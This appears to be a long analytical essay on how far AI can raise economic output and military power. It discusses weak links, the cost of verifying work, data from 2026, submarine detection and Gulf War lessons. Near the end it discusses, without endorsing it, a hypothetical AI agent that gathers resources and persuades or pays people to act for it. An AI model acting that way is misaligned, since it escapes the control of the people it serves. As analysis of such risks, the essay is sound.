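The calculation holds the total amount of labour and equipment fixed. It assumes that people who move are as good at their new work as those already doing it, and that the thousandfold figure already allows for the cost of computing. It also assumes that AI does nothing for the other 90% of the work. If superhuman engineering also made that work just 10% more productive, the gain under fixed proportions would be 22% instead of 11%, so this small improvement would add as much as the thousandfold one.

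### What past automation suggests

Nobody has measured the elasticity for AI across a whole economy. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses 0.3 and points out that studies of how easily machines replace workers nearly always find values below 1. It also reports that the share of American business income that goes to computers peaked at about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously. With an elasticity of 1, the share would have stayed the same.

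Under these assumptions, even extreme automation adds little to GDP. Software is about 2% of American GDP. If AI did all of that work with unlimited productivity, GDP would rise by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by less at 0.3. Half of all paid work accounts for a third of GDP, and if AI did that half, GDP would rise by about 18% at an elasticity of 0.3.

The 18% gain assumes that the people whose work AI takes over add nothing to the rest of the economy, because Jones and Tonetti change nothing else in this exercise. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as anyone else, the same model would give a gain of about 78%. The true figure depends on how many of them can move to other work, such as from accounting to electrical work, and how soon.

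Jones and Tonetti's historical work gives more reason to hope for growth. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. But if businesses had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, they would have lost 87% of the productivity growth that followed, meaning growth beyond what extra labour and equipment explain. Most of the benefit came from using machines for more tasks, and much less from improving them at tasks they already did. The estimate depends partly on asking ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated in each period, a step that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

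Growth in their simulations depends heavily on how fast machines improve. If AI continues the pattern of the whole business sector, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If every industry starts to behave like the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that case, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor accepts much of this reasoning but thinks automation will come sooner, and so expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. A review of the economic literature in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Weak links therefore make explosive growth depend on how quickly AI spreads to new tasks, but do not rule it out.

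Economists using the same formula can reach very different forecasts. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 forecasts that differ only in their inputs. According to Jones and Tonetti, Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expected 0.7.

### When checking becomes the expensive part

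*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) divides work into measurable tasks, where success can be turned into data, and non-measurable ones. A task that takes years of training can still be measurable, as mathematics is.

Each task has two costs. The cost of automating it rises with its complexity and falls as computing power and knowledge grow:

cost to automate = complexity / (computing power × knowledge)

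Knowledge here includes a company's private data. The cost of verifying the result depends on people:

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known / expert's experience

A programmer learns within a second whether code compiles, but an investor may wait ten years to learn whether a start-up was a good bet. Experience can lower the cost of judging a result, because an expert can often judge it before the outcome is known. It can also raise that cost if experts' wages rise faster with experience than their speed does.

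A company automates a task when a machine can do it for less than a person's wage. It can afford to verify the result when checking costs less than the task is worth. These two conditions give four zones:

| | People can afford to check the result | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone, such as a kernel that must pass a speed test | Runaway risk zone, such as a ten-year investment plan |
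| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone, such as tiling a bathroom | Pure tacit zone, such as winning a foreign government's trust |

In the model, agents' work counts as useful output only in the safe zone. Companies will still be tempted to use agents in the runaway risk zone, because the work is cheap and looks finished, and any harm from mistakes may fall on someone else. Catalini and colleagues warn against relying on a second AI to check the work, since it may miss the same errors as the first.

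They predict that the price of measurable work will fall towards the cost of computing, however prestigious the work used to be. Experienced people who can judge results will become scarce, as will reliable records of what happened and companies willing to accept liability for mistakes. The number of experienced people may even shrink, because beginners gain experience by doing the routine work that AI takes over.

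In this model, output is held back only because some work stays unverified, wastes resources and does damage, which is a different limit from Jones and Tonetti's. The formula that combines the two kinds of work has an elasticity of substitution of 1. If measurable work had a weight of 0.3, a thousandfold increase in verified work would multiply effective labour by about eight. If people found cheap ways to verify much more work, this model would allow far more growth than one in which weak links strongly limit output.

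So far the theory has little data to support it. Catalini and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI would transform the global economy within 12 to 24 months, and the figures for the rest of the year show little sign of that. Their prediction about beginners has some support. A study they cite found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI.

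### Research or ordinary jobs

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, disputes the claim, often made by leaders of AI companies, that research will be the main source of AI's future value. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Erdil and Barnett attribute about half of that growth to more and better equipment, and only about a fifth, or 0.4 percentage points a year, to research and development.

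They also estimate that output responds about five times as strongly to labour in general as to research. On their figures, doubling all labour would raise output by about 52%, while doubling research would raise it by about 9%. They calculate that research would have about half the effect of labour even if it explained all the productivity growth that equipment does not. Much of the benefit of research also goes to other companies, which gives each company less reason to pay for it.

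These averages come from decades in which research effort grew slowly, so they are weak evidence of what a sudden thousandfold increase would do. Erdil and Barnett also expected AI to automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it took over research. For checkable research, the order was reversed. Mathematics changed radically in 2026, but Noah Smith notes on his blog Noahpinion that employment in long-distance trucking was slightly higher than ten years earlier.

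Their prediction may still hold for laboratory science. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of 14 typical tasks in a medical scientist's job. The most important of the 14 was following safety procedures when handling toxic materials.

### The economy in 2026

AI companies' sales grew very fast. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue reached $16.8 billion, and the company was profitable on an adjusted basis, according to Dina's *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (2026). By the end of October its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That equals about 0.24% of American GDP, although some of the customers are abroad. If customers gained twice what they paid, the company would add about half a percent to output, which is hard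 to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

*Productivity and Costs* (2026), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, puts output per hour in the third quarter 2.4% above a year earlier, close to the average annual growth of 2.2% since 1947. Growth in the quarter itself was faster, at an annual rate of 4.9%, the highest since 2020. The bureau's earlier estimate, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was lower, so the figures are still being revised. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the year.

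Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effects on productivity and jobs have been small so far. They think the recent improvement in productivity mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI. They see some effect on people early in their careers and on a few narrow occupations, but total hours worked in American business still rose by 0.2% over the year.

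Data centre construction is much easier to see. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. But he estimates that the boom has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because the United States imports most of the equipment. Adding the effect of higher share prices on spending brings the figure to 0.6%.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports a much larger estimate by Torsten Slok of the investment company Apollo. Furman's figure for data centre spending above its earlier trend is also 1.3% of GDP, so much of the difference may come from how each economist treats imports. These estimates measure the effects of building and financing AI and leave out what customers produce with it.

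### Weak links, slow adoption or too little time

Three explanations for AI's small effect so far are equally consistent with the national figures. Weak links may limit the benefit even for companies that use AI fully. Adoption may be slow, so only a few companies benefit. Or companies may have adopted AI but had too little time to reorganise around it.

The effects of weak links, slow adoption and lack of time can also multiply. Suppose weak links limit the eventual gain in output to 11%, companies that produce a fifth of output use AI intensively, and those companies have so far achieved a quarter of their eventual gain. The gain to date is then 11% × 0.2 × 0.25, or about 0.6%. As adoption spread and time passed, the gain would eventually reach the full 11%. It would exceed that only if something removed the weak links.

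Carollo and colleagues provide direct evidence of slow adoption. They find that most companies use AI lightly or not at all, though the number of users is growing fast.

Time must also explain part of it. When the Federal Reserve economists did most of their analysis in June, ChatGPT was three and a half years old, and many of the strongest results in mathematics came even later. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones on electricity. Thomas Edison was experimenting with electric light in the 1870s, and electricity took about fifty years to transform factories and cities. Even that transformation did not lift American growth above its long-run average of about 2% a year.

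To detect weak links, economists need to look at organisations that already use AI as much as they can. Anthropic is the best-documented case. Its engineers' output of code grew far more than the pace of its models' improvement did, and slow adoption can't explain the difference. The amount of code overstates the gain in productivity, and AI research may be unlike other industries, but weak links would produce this pattern.

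### How output could still rise greatly

Soon after AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture in July, Smith gave three reasons to expect large gains even if machines never become much wiser than clever people.

AI is easy to copy. A country can't quickly train more engineers, but it can build data centres and robots with its own savings, and each person could eventually direct many machines. Smith compares this to discovering how to manufacture land in any city. But copies of an AI that can do only work that can be checked would soon run into the limits in the table. The argument therefore depends on robots and on AI that can do a wide range of jobs.

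AI could also collect tacit knowledge, know-how that nobody has written down. Smith's example is the German company Zeiss, whose mirrors for chipmaking machines are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. He argues that rivals can't steal the method because it consists of countless small tricks spread among many employees. Sensors and cameras could record what such workers do, and AI could suggest improvements and learn from the results. The factory would still need time to try each suggestion. Smith also expects weaker companies to catch up with stronger ones, which would spread the benefit.

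Finally, some parts of nature or society may follow patterns too complicated for a person to grasp but regular enough for a machine to use. Language seems to follow patterns of this kind. Smith calls these patterns "cloud laws" and suggests that turbulence, new materials and perhaps economics may have them too. Nobody knows how many exist. If there are many, AI could improve work that has been slow for centuries, which would be worth far more than another gain in mathematics.

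Tacit knowledge and cloud laws would help by turning weak links into tasks that machines can do. The checkable share of the economy can also grow in other ways. Companies already write tests and simulated office tasks for AI to train on, and Catalini and colleagues expect AI itself to turn more of the world into data. Under fixed proportions, a thousandfold improvement in 10% of the work raises output by 11%, and the same improvement in 30% of the work raises it by 43%. At 90%, output would be almost ten times as high.

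The largest gains therefore come last, when few weak links remain. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) also concludes that growth will not speed up much until AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. People who hurry to automate them may call work checkable when they have only found a convenient score for it. For example, a hospital that rewards short stays will shorten them whether or not its patients recover.

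### Who captures the gains

Suppose checkable work costs $3.4 trillion a year, which is 10% of a $34 trillion economy, and AI can do the same work for a thousandth of that. A company with no competitors could charge slightly less than the old price and keep nearly all of the $3.4 trillion. If several companies sold equally good models, competition would push the price towards the $3.4 billion cost of computing, and customers would get almost the whole benefit.

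The leading American developers have similar amounts of computing power and release similar models within months of each other, so competition should pass much of the gain to customers. The history of computers supports this. Manufacturers sold far more computing power every decade, but businesses now spend a smaller share of income on it than in 2000.

Competition has less effect on prices when the thing everyone needs is scarce, as computing hardware was in 2026. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing. That is about 11 years of revenue at its October rate, although much of it is due after 2030. Memory chip prices also rose. Furman calculates that seven companies tied to the AI boom account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American shares since ChatGPT appeared. Share prices reflect hopes about future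 profits, so some of these gains may vanish.

Workers have gained less than owners. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that 52.7% of business output went to employees in the third quarter, the lowest share since records began in 1947. Real hourly pay rose 0.7% over the year, less than a third as fast as productivity. The figures do not show how much of this is due to AI.

If hardware becomes plentiful, the advantage should move to whoever has the next scarce input. That could be electricity, land, factories or experienced people who can tell good work from bad. Those with the most computing power could buy some of these, but they would be competing with every other company that wanted them.

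An economic lead can keep widening only if the leader keeps enough of the gains to reinvest. On the evidence from 2026, chip owners and their suppliers are better able to do this than developers that rent chips. A developer would do better if its models became much stronger than anyone else's, because it could then charge more for them or reserve them for its own businesses.

Weak links also make an economy easier to damage than to enlarge. If inputs must be used in fixed proportions, a thousandfold improvement in one-tenth of the work adds only 11% to output. But an attacker who halves the supply of an essential input halves the output of everything that depends on it until someone repairs the damage. Jones warns that a criminal could use an AI with superhuman software skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

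## From discoveries to military power

In an economy, a breakthrough in one task adds little while the other tasks stay slow. War could be different, because a state only has to become stronger than its enemy, and disabling one essential part of the enemy's forces may be enough. But the state must still complete a series of steps before its own forces can use a discovery in battle, and machines can check the early steps much better than the later ones.

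### From a design to an army that can use it

The table follows a new weapon from design to war. Doctrine means the principles that tell a force how to fight.

| Step | What a machine can check | What needs trials | What only combat shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Whether the design meets its specification | Whether materials behave as expected | Whether it was the right specification |
| Simulation | Thousands of variants against known physics | Whether the simulation matches reality | Enemy tactics that nobody modelled |
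| Physical test | Measurements from each trial | Reliability, range and accuracy | Performance under fire |
| Production | Plans, schedules and sizes of parts | Whether a factory can make thousands alike | Whether it can replace losses fast enough |
| Training | Scores in a simulator | Exercises against a skilled opponent | Whether crews keep their skill when afraid |
| Doctrine | Results of computer war games | Large exercises | Whether it works once the enemy adapts |
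| Command | Routes, timetables and supplies | Staff exercises | Whether commanders understood the enemy |

Trials take time even if the design is perfect. A missile that works 90% of the time has slightly less than a 5% chance of passing 29 test firings in a row. So an army that wants 95% confidence that its missile is more than 90% reliable needs 29 successes in a row. For 99% reliability, it needs about 300. Good simulations can reduce these numbers, but only if they include everything that might go wrong.

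The US Navy carried out very few live tests of its Mark 14 torpedo before the Second World War, partly because torpedoes were expensive. Submarine captains soon reported that the torpedoes passed under their targets, exploded too early or hit without exploding. The Navy's weapons bureau blamed the crews. In June 1942, officers in Australia fired a few torpedoes through a fishing net and found that they ran about three metres too deep. The Navy did not fix all the faults until the autumn of 1943.

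Production is slow too. An army that has 2,000 tanks and buys 100 a year needs ten years to replace half of them, however good the new design is. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the design of military drones a "tame" problem, because it has clear limits and criteria for success. It calls securing supply chains or reorganising armed forces around AI a "wicked" problem, because each attempted solution can create new difficulties. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, quotes a similar view from Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, who thinks AI's effect on the military depends mainly on "the assimilation process".

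More computing power might help commanders directly. Pruet and colleagues describe traps in which a move looks attractive until its consequences appear several decisions later. A side that can plan further ahead could set traps that its opponent cannot foresee. But if each decision offers ten options and a computer examines every sequence, looking one step further ahead takes ten times as much computing. Chess programs avoid most of this work by ignoring poor moves, but in chess the rules and the positions of all the pieces are known, while a commander often has to guess.

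### The case for dominance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that superhuman AI could bring military dominance in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. His example is the Gulf War of 1991, when a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to the coalition's 20-to-30-year technological lead, including guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights.

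Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. At ten years of progress per year, a lead of two or three years would amount to 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, equal to the coalition's lead. He thinks the leader could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival used them. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each missile. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* dates a similar danger to the mid-2030s.

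Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys their critical infrastructure, but could not stop them from retaliating with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also prevent nuclear retaliation. The researchers expect states to threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that seems likely to produce such a monopoly, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They also suggest that a state with the only superintelligence might overwhelm its rivals as the Spanish conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. The Spanish, however, had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed many of the defenders.

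Both arguments assume AI that is superhuman at almost everything, and Aschenbrenner also assumes that it solves robotics. Suppose a rival has 400 missiles and the leader wants 1,000 interceptors for each one. If factories make 2,000 a year, building them all would take 200 years. AI that was superhuman only at checkable work could improve the interceptor's design and guidance software, but people would still have to build many more factories.

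Pruet and colleagues use the term "spiky AI" for systems with extraordinary abilities in narrow areas, such as cybersecurity. They also note that leading models have so far tended to improve at mathematics, coding, writing and other tasks together. An advantage only in checkable work may therefore be just a stage on the way to Aschenbrenner's scenario.

### Finding missile submarines

The hardest part of a disarming strike would be finding submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that an attacker would have to locate all of its rival's nuclear weapons, including those at sea. The attacker could not easily disable them by hacking instead. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the first nuclear weapons contained no computers, and even missiles can work with 1950s technology.

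Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if, by 2030, AI made research on undersea sensing ten times as fast. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress and reached the level otherwise expected in 2130. The United States plans to build 12 Columbia-class missile submarines, the last of which should retire in the 2080s. Before that submarine's first patrol, sensing technology would be about fifty years ahead of what its designers could have expected it to face by retirement.

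Research can become ten times faster only if the parts that stay at their old speed now take up no more than a tenth of the time. Suppose building sensors and testing them at sea takes up half of the research time. Even if AI did the rest instantly, research would be only twice as fast, and by 2040 the field would have reached the level otherwise expected in 2050. More money could pay for more trials at once, but each trial would still need ships, crews and suitable weather.

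Pruet and colleagues give the example of detecting submarines by their magnetism. A steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and superconducting sensors can measure very small distortions. The sensors need extreme cooling, so a superconductor that worked at higher temperatures would make them much easier to use at sea. AI may help to find one, although Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough in February 2026.

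Such a material would not be enough to make the ocean transparent. The distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor must be 1,000 times as sensitive to detect it ten times as far away. If that gain in sensitivity raised the range from 500 metres to 5 kilometres, each sensor would cover about 79 square kilometres. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, writes that American missile submarines can use tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Covering 30 million would take about 380,000 fixed sensors. Fewer moving drones could search the same area, but a submarine could move into water they had already searched.

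China and Russia keep their missile submarines in smaller areas near home, because American submarines could detect them more easily in the open ocean. Monitoring the South China Sea, which covers about 3.5 million square kilometres, would take about 45,000 of the same sensors. But China could remove or jam them, and its ships and aircraft would threaten anyone who came to replace them. Stefanick expects new technology to help a country protect its submarines near home before it helps a distant enemy find them.

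Sonar, which detects submarines by sound, also has limits. Computers can separate faint signals from noise, but more sensitive detection also produces more false alarms, and the enemy can use decoys. Stefanick says passive sonar, which only listens, seems to be losing range as submarines get quieter. They are already so quiet that they sometimes collide. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming seas are also shortening the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas it examines.

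Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined AI, quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics. He concluded that only AI applied to passive sonar could improve submarine detection, and only gradually. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades, but David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering, argues that AI is making the ocean transparent.

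Asia Times reports that Stupples thinks this could happen by the mid-2030s. It also reports that Chinese articles describe a detection system that would leave enemy submarines with a 5% chance of survival. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute point out that such a system would need many layers of connected sensors and probably a lot of data on the submarines it was looking for.

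Even a 5% chance of each submarine surviving might be enough to deter an attack. If ten were at sea and their chances were independent, the chance that at least one survived would be 40% (1 − 0.95^10). An American missile submarine can carry about 20 missiles, most with several warheads. If a single weakness exposed the whole fleet, the chance of retaliation could be as low as 5%, but the attacker would have to be sure of this in advance, and its navy cannot count the submarines it misses in peacetime.

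Sanchez and Stefanick seem right for now. Both wrote before AI's most dramatic results in late 2026, so their timetables may be too long. But faster mathematics does not remove noise, enemy countermeasures or the need to build and maintain thousands of sensors.

### Technology and mistakes in the Gulf War

In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the military analyst Stephen Biddle challenges the idea that technology alone kept the coalition's losses so low in the Gulf War. The coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. Every published forecast of losses was at least three times too high, and most were more than ten times too high.

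Better tanks do not seem to explain this. US Marines fought mostly in tanks from the 1960s but lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At an American training centre in the Mojave Desert, Army units with the modern M1A1 tank almost always lost mock battles to a highly skilled team that simulated the Soviet-built T-72, which Iraq also had.

Biddle argues that new weapons let skilled troops exploit Iraqi mistakes. At the Battle of 73 Easting, Iraqi crews had piled sand around their vehicles instead of digging them in. The piles showed American gunners where to aim and did not stop their shells. Iraqi lookouts also failed to warn the main force, so many crews were probably outside their vehicles when the attack began. In about 40 minutes, one American unit with nine tanks and 12 lighter vehicles hit 69 Iraqi armoured vehicles.

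Researchers then simulated the battle in detail on a computer, changing one or two conditions at a time. Thermal sights detect heat, so they let the Americans see through a sandstorm. Iraqi crews had learned to shelter away from their vehicles because their enemy controlled the air.

| American advantages | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights, air supremacy | Exposed positions, no warning | 2 |
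| Thermal sights, air supremacy | Exposed positions | About 2 |
| Thermal sights, air supremacy | No warning | 5 |
| Thermal sights, air supremacy | None | Almost 50 |
| Air supremacy | Exposed positions, no warning | 16 |
| Air supremacy | Exposed positions | 39 |
| Neither | Exposed positions, no warning | 40 |
| Both, but attackers arrive in small groups | Exposed positions, no warning | Over 25 |

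Against defenders who made no mistakes, the Americans lost over 70% of their vehicles despite having the same technology. Thermal sights could not detect a tank hidden below ground level. The Iraqi crews stayed hidden until they could see the Americans, so the fighting took place at close range. But one serious mistake was enough to lose the battle, because modern weapons let the enemy exploit it so quickly.

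Critics offered other explanations. Daryl Press argued that either superior technology or superior skill would have been enough. He cited a battle at Wadi al-Batin, where Iraqi tanks fired at close range and still lost badly. Biddle (1997) replied in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* that these crews were not skilled either. At least 76 T-72s scored only four to 11 hits in total, yet they destroyed four M1 tanks. Thomas Keaney emphasised air power, while Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts emphasised the coalition's better knowledge of what was happening on the battlefield.

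Biddle's evidence is strongest on why coalition losses were so low, but it does not show that a better-trained Iraq would have won the war. The simulation covers only one battle, and its results depend on how well it represents real fighting. It also tests only a technological lead like the coalition's. A lead much longer than the coalition's 20 to 30 years might overcome even a skilled defender, since a sensor that could find buried tanks, for example, would have removed much of the benefit of digging in.

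When the lead is smaller, the enemy's skill probably matters a great deal. According to Biddle, technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies. A state with well-trained forces and better AI could therefore defeat a poorly trained opponent with few losses, but the same AI would help it much less against an army as skilled as its own.

### Four years with the only atomic bomb

The United States alone once had a far more powerful discovery. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the US atomic monopoly lasted from July 16, 1945, when it tested the first bomb, until the Soviet test on August 29, 1949. In those four years, the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The United States responded to the blockade with an airlift and also sent bombers to Britain, but the bombers could not carry atomic bombs.

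The United States had very few atomic bombs at first. In April 1947, it probably had parts for seven, none of them fully assembled. Jacob Battle writes that Strategic Air Command, the force that would have dropped them, had half its intended staff that year. It also had only 22 suitable aircraft and no access to the bombs. The stockpile reached 50 in 1948. Each bomb took two days to assemble and there were only two assembly teams, so preparing them all would have taken about 50 days.

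A larger attack might not have been decisive either. A committee of officers considered one in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, a secret report from May 1949. The war plan called for attacks on 70 target areas in about 30 days. The committee assumed that every planned bomb would reach its target, and estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could still advance rapidly into Western Europe and the Middle East, although fuel shortages would later weaken it. The committee still strongly favoured using the bomb early in any such war, which it saw as the only quick way to do serious damage.

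The Joint Chiefs broadly accepted these conclusions but doubted that anyone could firmly evaluate the psychological effects. Physicists had tested the bomb in the desert, and planners could calculate how many factories it would destroy, but there was no comparable way to test whether the Soviet leaders would give in.

This comparison may underestimate AI, judging by Hendrycks and colleagues' argument. The atomic bomb was one weapon, whereas superintelligence could speed up all military research. The United States did not test a hydrogen bomb until 1952 or have working intercontinental missiles until 1959. If it had developed both by 1947 and built them in large numbers, its nuclear monopoly would have been much more threatening. Copying software is also easier than making plutonium.

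But if AI is superhuman only at checkable work, the comparison fits better. In 1945, the United States already had a working bomb design. Over the next few years, it was short of plutonium, aircraft and trained crews, and a better design would have helped only with the plutonium shortage.

### What could shift the balance quickly

Armed forces can use a better program much sooner than a better weapon, because they already have the equipment and people trained to operate it. On February 25, 1991, an American Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to fire at an incoming Iraqi missile, which killed 28 soldiers. A tiny rounding error in how the battery's software measured time had grown to a third of a second after about 100 hours of continuous use. The missile travelled more than half a kilometre in that third of a second, so the system looked for it in the wrong place. Corrected software arrived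 the next day.

A program can test for this kind of fault in seconds, but someone has to specify how long crews will leave the system running. The Patriot's designers expected crews to move it often and run it for only a few hours at a time.

Engineers can also test software for sonar, radar, jamming and missile guidance against recordings, then install it on equipment already in service. These improvements could shift the military balance without requiring much new judgement, especially if the enemy did not know about them. Broken codes and secret software flaws could too, although someone would still have to decide when to use them. These advances could make a well-trained force much more effective against an opponent like Iraq in 1991, but they would not disarm a nuclear power.

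New drones and interceptors require more factories and trials, but not necessarily better strategy. The state with the most computing power may not have the advantage in these weapons. China has far less computing power than the United States, but it makes most of the world's small drones.

A disarming nuclear strike depends much more on judgement. Machines could improve the sensors, the missiles and the plan, but a government would have to decide whether it had found every weapon and whether its rival would fire first if it noticed the preparations. Conquering or coercing a country raises similar problems. The United States won the ground war against Iraq in 100 hours in 1991 and took Baghdad in about three weeks in 2003. It then fought an insurgency there for years, despite having better technology than in 1991.

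## Judgement about strategy and people: is it needed, and can AI acquire it?

Before invading Iraq in 2003, the American government badly misjudged how millions of people would react to an occupation. Better missiles or faster software would not have corrected that mistake. An actor with vast computing power and superhuman tools could make the same kind of mistake, but its rivals could not count on that if good human strategists are already about as good as anyone can be, or if the training that made AI superhuman at mathematics also gives it good judgement.

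### Why more intelligence may add little to strategy

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that intelligence brings diminishing returns as plans get longer. People can judge a bridge design or a piece of software as soon as it is finished, but they need ten years to judge a company's ten-year strategy. Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They expect the AI chief executive to add little, because the world is too chaotic for elaborate long-range plans.

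Weather forecasting shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose today's measurements contain an error δ that doubles every d days, and a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ. The forecast then stays useful for

t = d × log₂(Δ/δ)

days. If errors double every two days, measurements 1,000 times as accurate add only about 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds 20 more.

Barak and Edelman also cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors scored higher, at about 1.2, but earned a third as much. Barak and Edelman reason that if quick thinking were the key to leadership, companies would choose their leaders from the top 0.1%. But chief executives' scores rise with company size, from 0.4 in the smallest firms to 0.85 in the largest, so intelligence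 does seem to help. The data also cover only people, so they are a weak guide to a machine far outside the human range.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study AI at Princeton, make a related argument about "irreducible error". Much of the error in predicting an election, for example, comes from chance, and they think trained people are already close to the best accuracy possible. The AI researcher François Chollet suggested in March 2026 that intelligence itself has an upper bound. He compared improving it to making a ball rounder, which hardly matters once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. Machines would still be faster and have better memory, but he thinks people can get most of those advantages from tools. The investor Clifford Sosin thinks the limit is "contact with reality". In his view, a better reasoner can fill the gaps between known facts, which is enough for mathematics,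 but someone still has to collect new facts.

Sosin's limit is the least troublesome for a rich actor, which can pay for surveys, sensors and trials. If Chollet is right, even enormous computing power would not produce much better strategy.

### What human strategists might lack

*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an online essay, takes the opposite view. It argues that the most important threshold is an AI agent better than the best groups of humans at "real-world strategic action", which includes predicting and persuading people, building coalitions and gathering resources over several years. Weaknesses elsewhere would not stop such an agent, because it could pay or persuade people to do whatever it could not do itself. A commenter objected that the humans would have AI tools too, so the standard to beat would keep rising. The essay's author replied that the agent could use most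 of the same tools.

Both camps expect AI to excel at well-defined work. They disagree about what an actor with excellent human strategists and superhuman tools would still lack. Barak and Edelman think such an actor would lack very little.

The actor might lack time to decide. An executive who spends five minutes on each proposal can judge 120 in a ten-hour day, while thousands of AI agents could produce far more. The actor could let machines make most of these decisions. Frequent choices, such as prices and delivery routes, usually give quick feedback, so AI can learn to make them well. Rare choices, such as whether to sign a treaty, usually leave people time to think. A nuclear alert is a dangerous exception because it is rare but urgent.

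The actor might also be unable to use strategies that nobody can explain. Barak and Edelman expect an AI adviser to show how a decision would improve a measurable outcome such as market share. An AI chief executive might instead recommend something like a queen sacrifice in chess, which makes sense only after examining a huge number of replies. They doubt that such strategies work in the real world, or that a sensible board would follow one blindly. A reader of their essay pointed out that they have to show that no such strategy works, because an AI needs to find only one.

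Chaos may limit a strategist's advantage in each decision, but a small advantage can still be valuable over many decisions. A side with a 55% chance of winning each of a series of independent contests will win the majority of 101 contests about 84% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 more than 99.9% of the time. Strategists can also respond to events they didn't predict, as a cyclist stays upright in gusts of wind by correcting quickly. An AI that noticed mistakes sooner than its rivals did might do well without any long-range plan.

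On balance, a compute-rich actor could gain a great deal without superhuman judgement, though less against an opponent with equally good strategists.

### Two readings of the Riemann proof

If superhuman judgement would help, the next question is whether AI developers can produce it with their existing methods. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". Yudkowsky compares the proof to a company announcing that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. A bomb needs about 90%, but most of the enrichment work is done by 15%.

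Taken literally, this claim does not cover judgement about people, because nobody can test that definitively. Yudkowsky is concerned that AI could still acquire such judgement indirectly, through AI research, which can be tested. Williams takes the opposite view, that models that prove theorems still struggle to plan a wedding.

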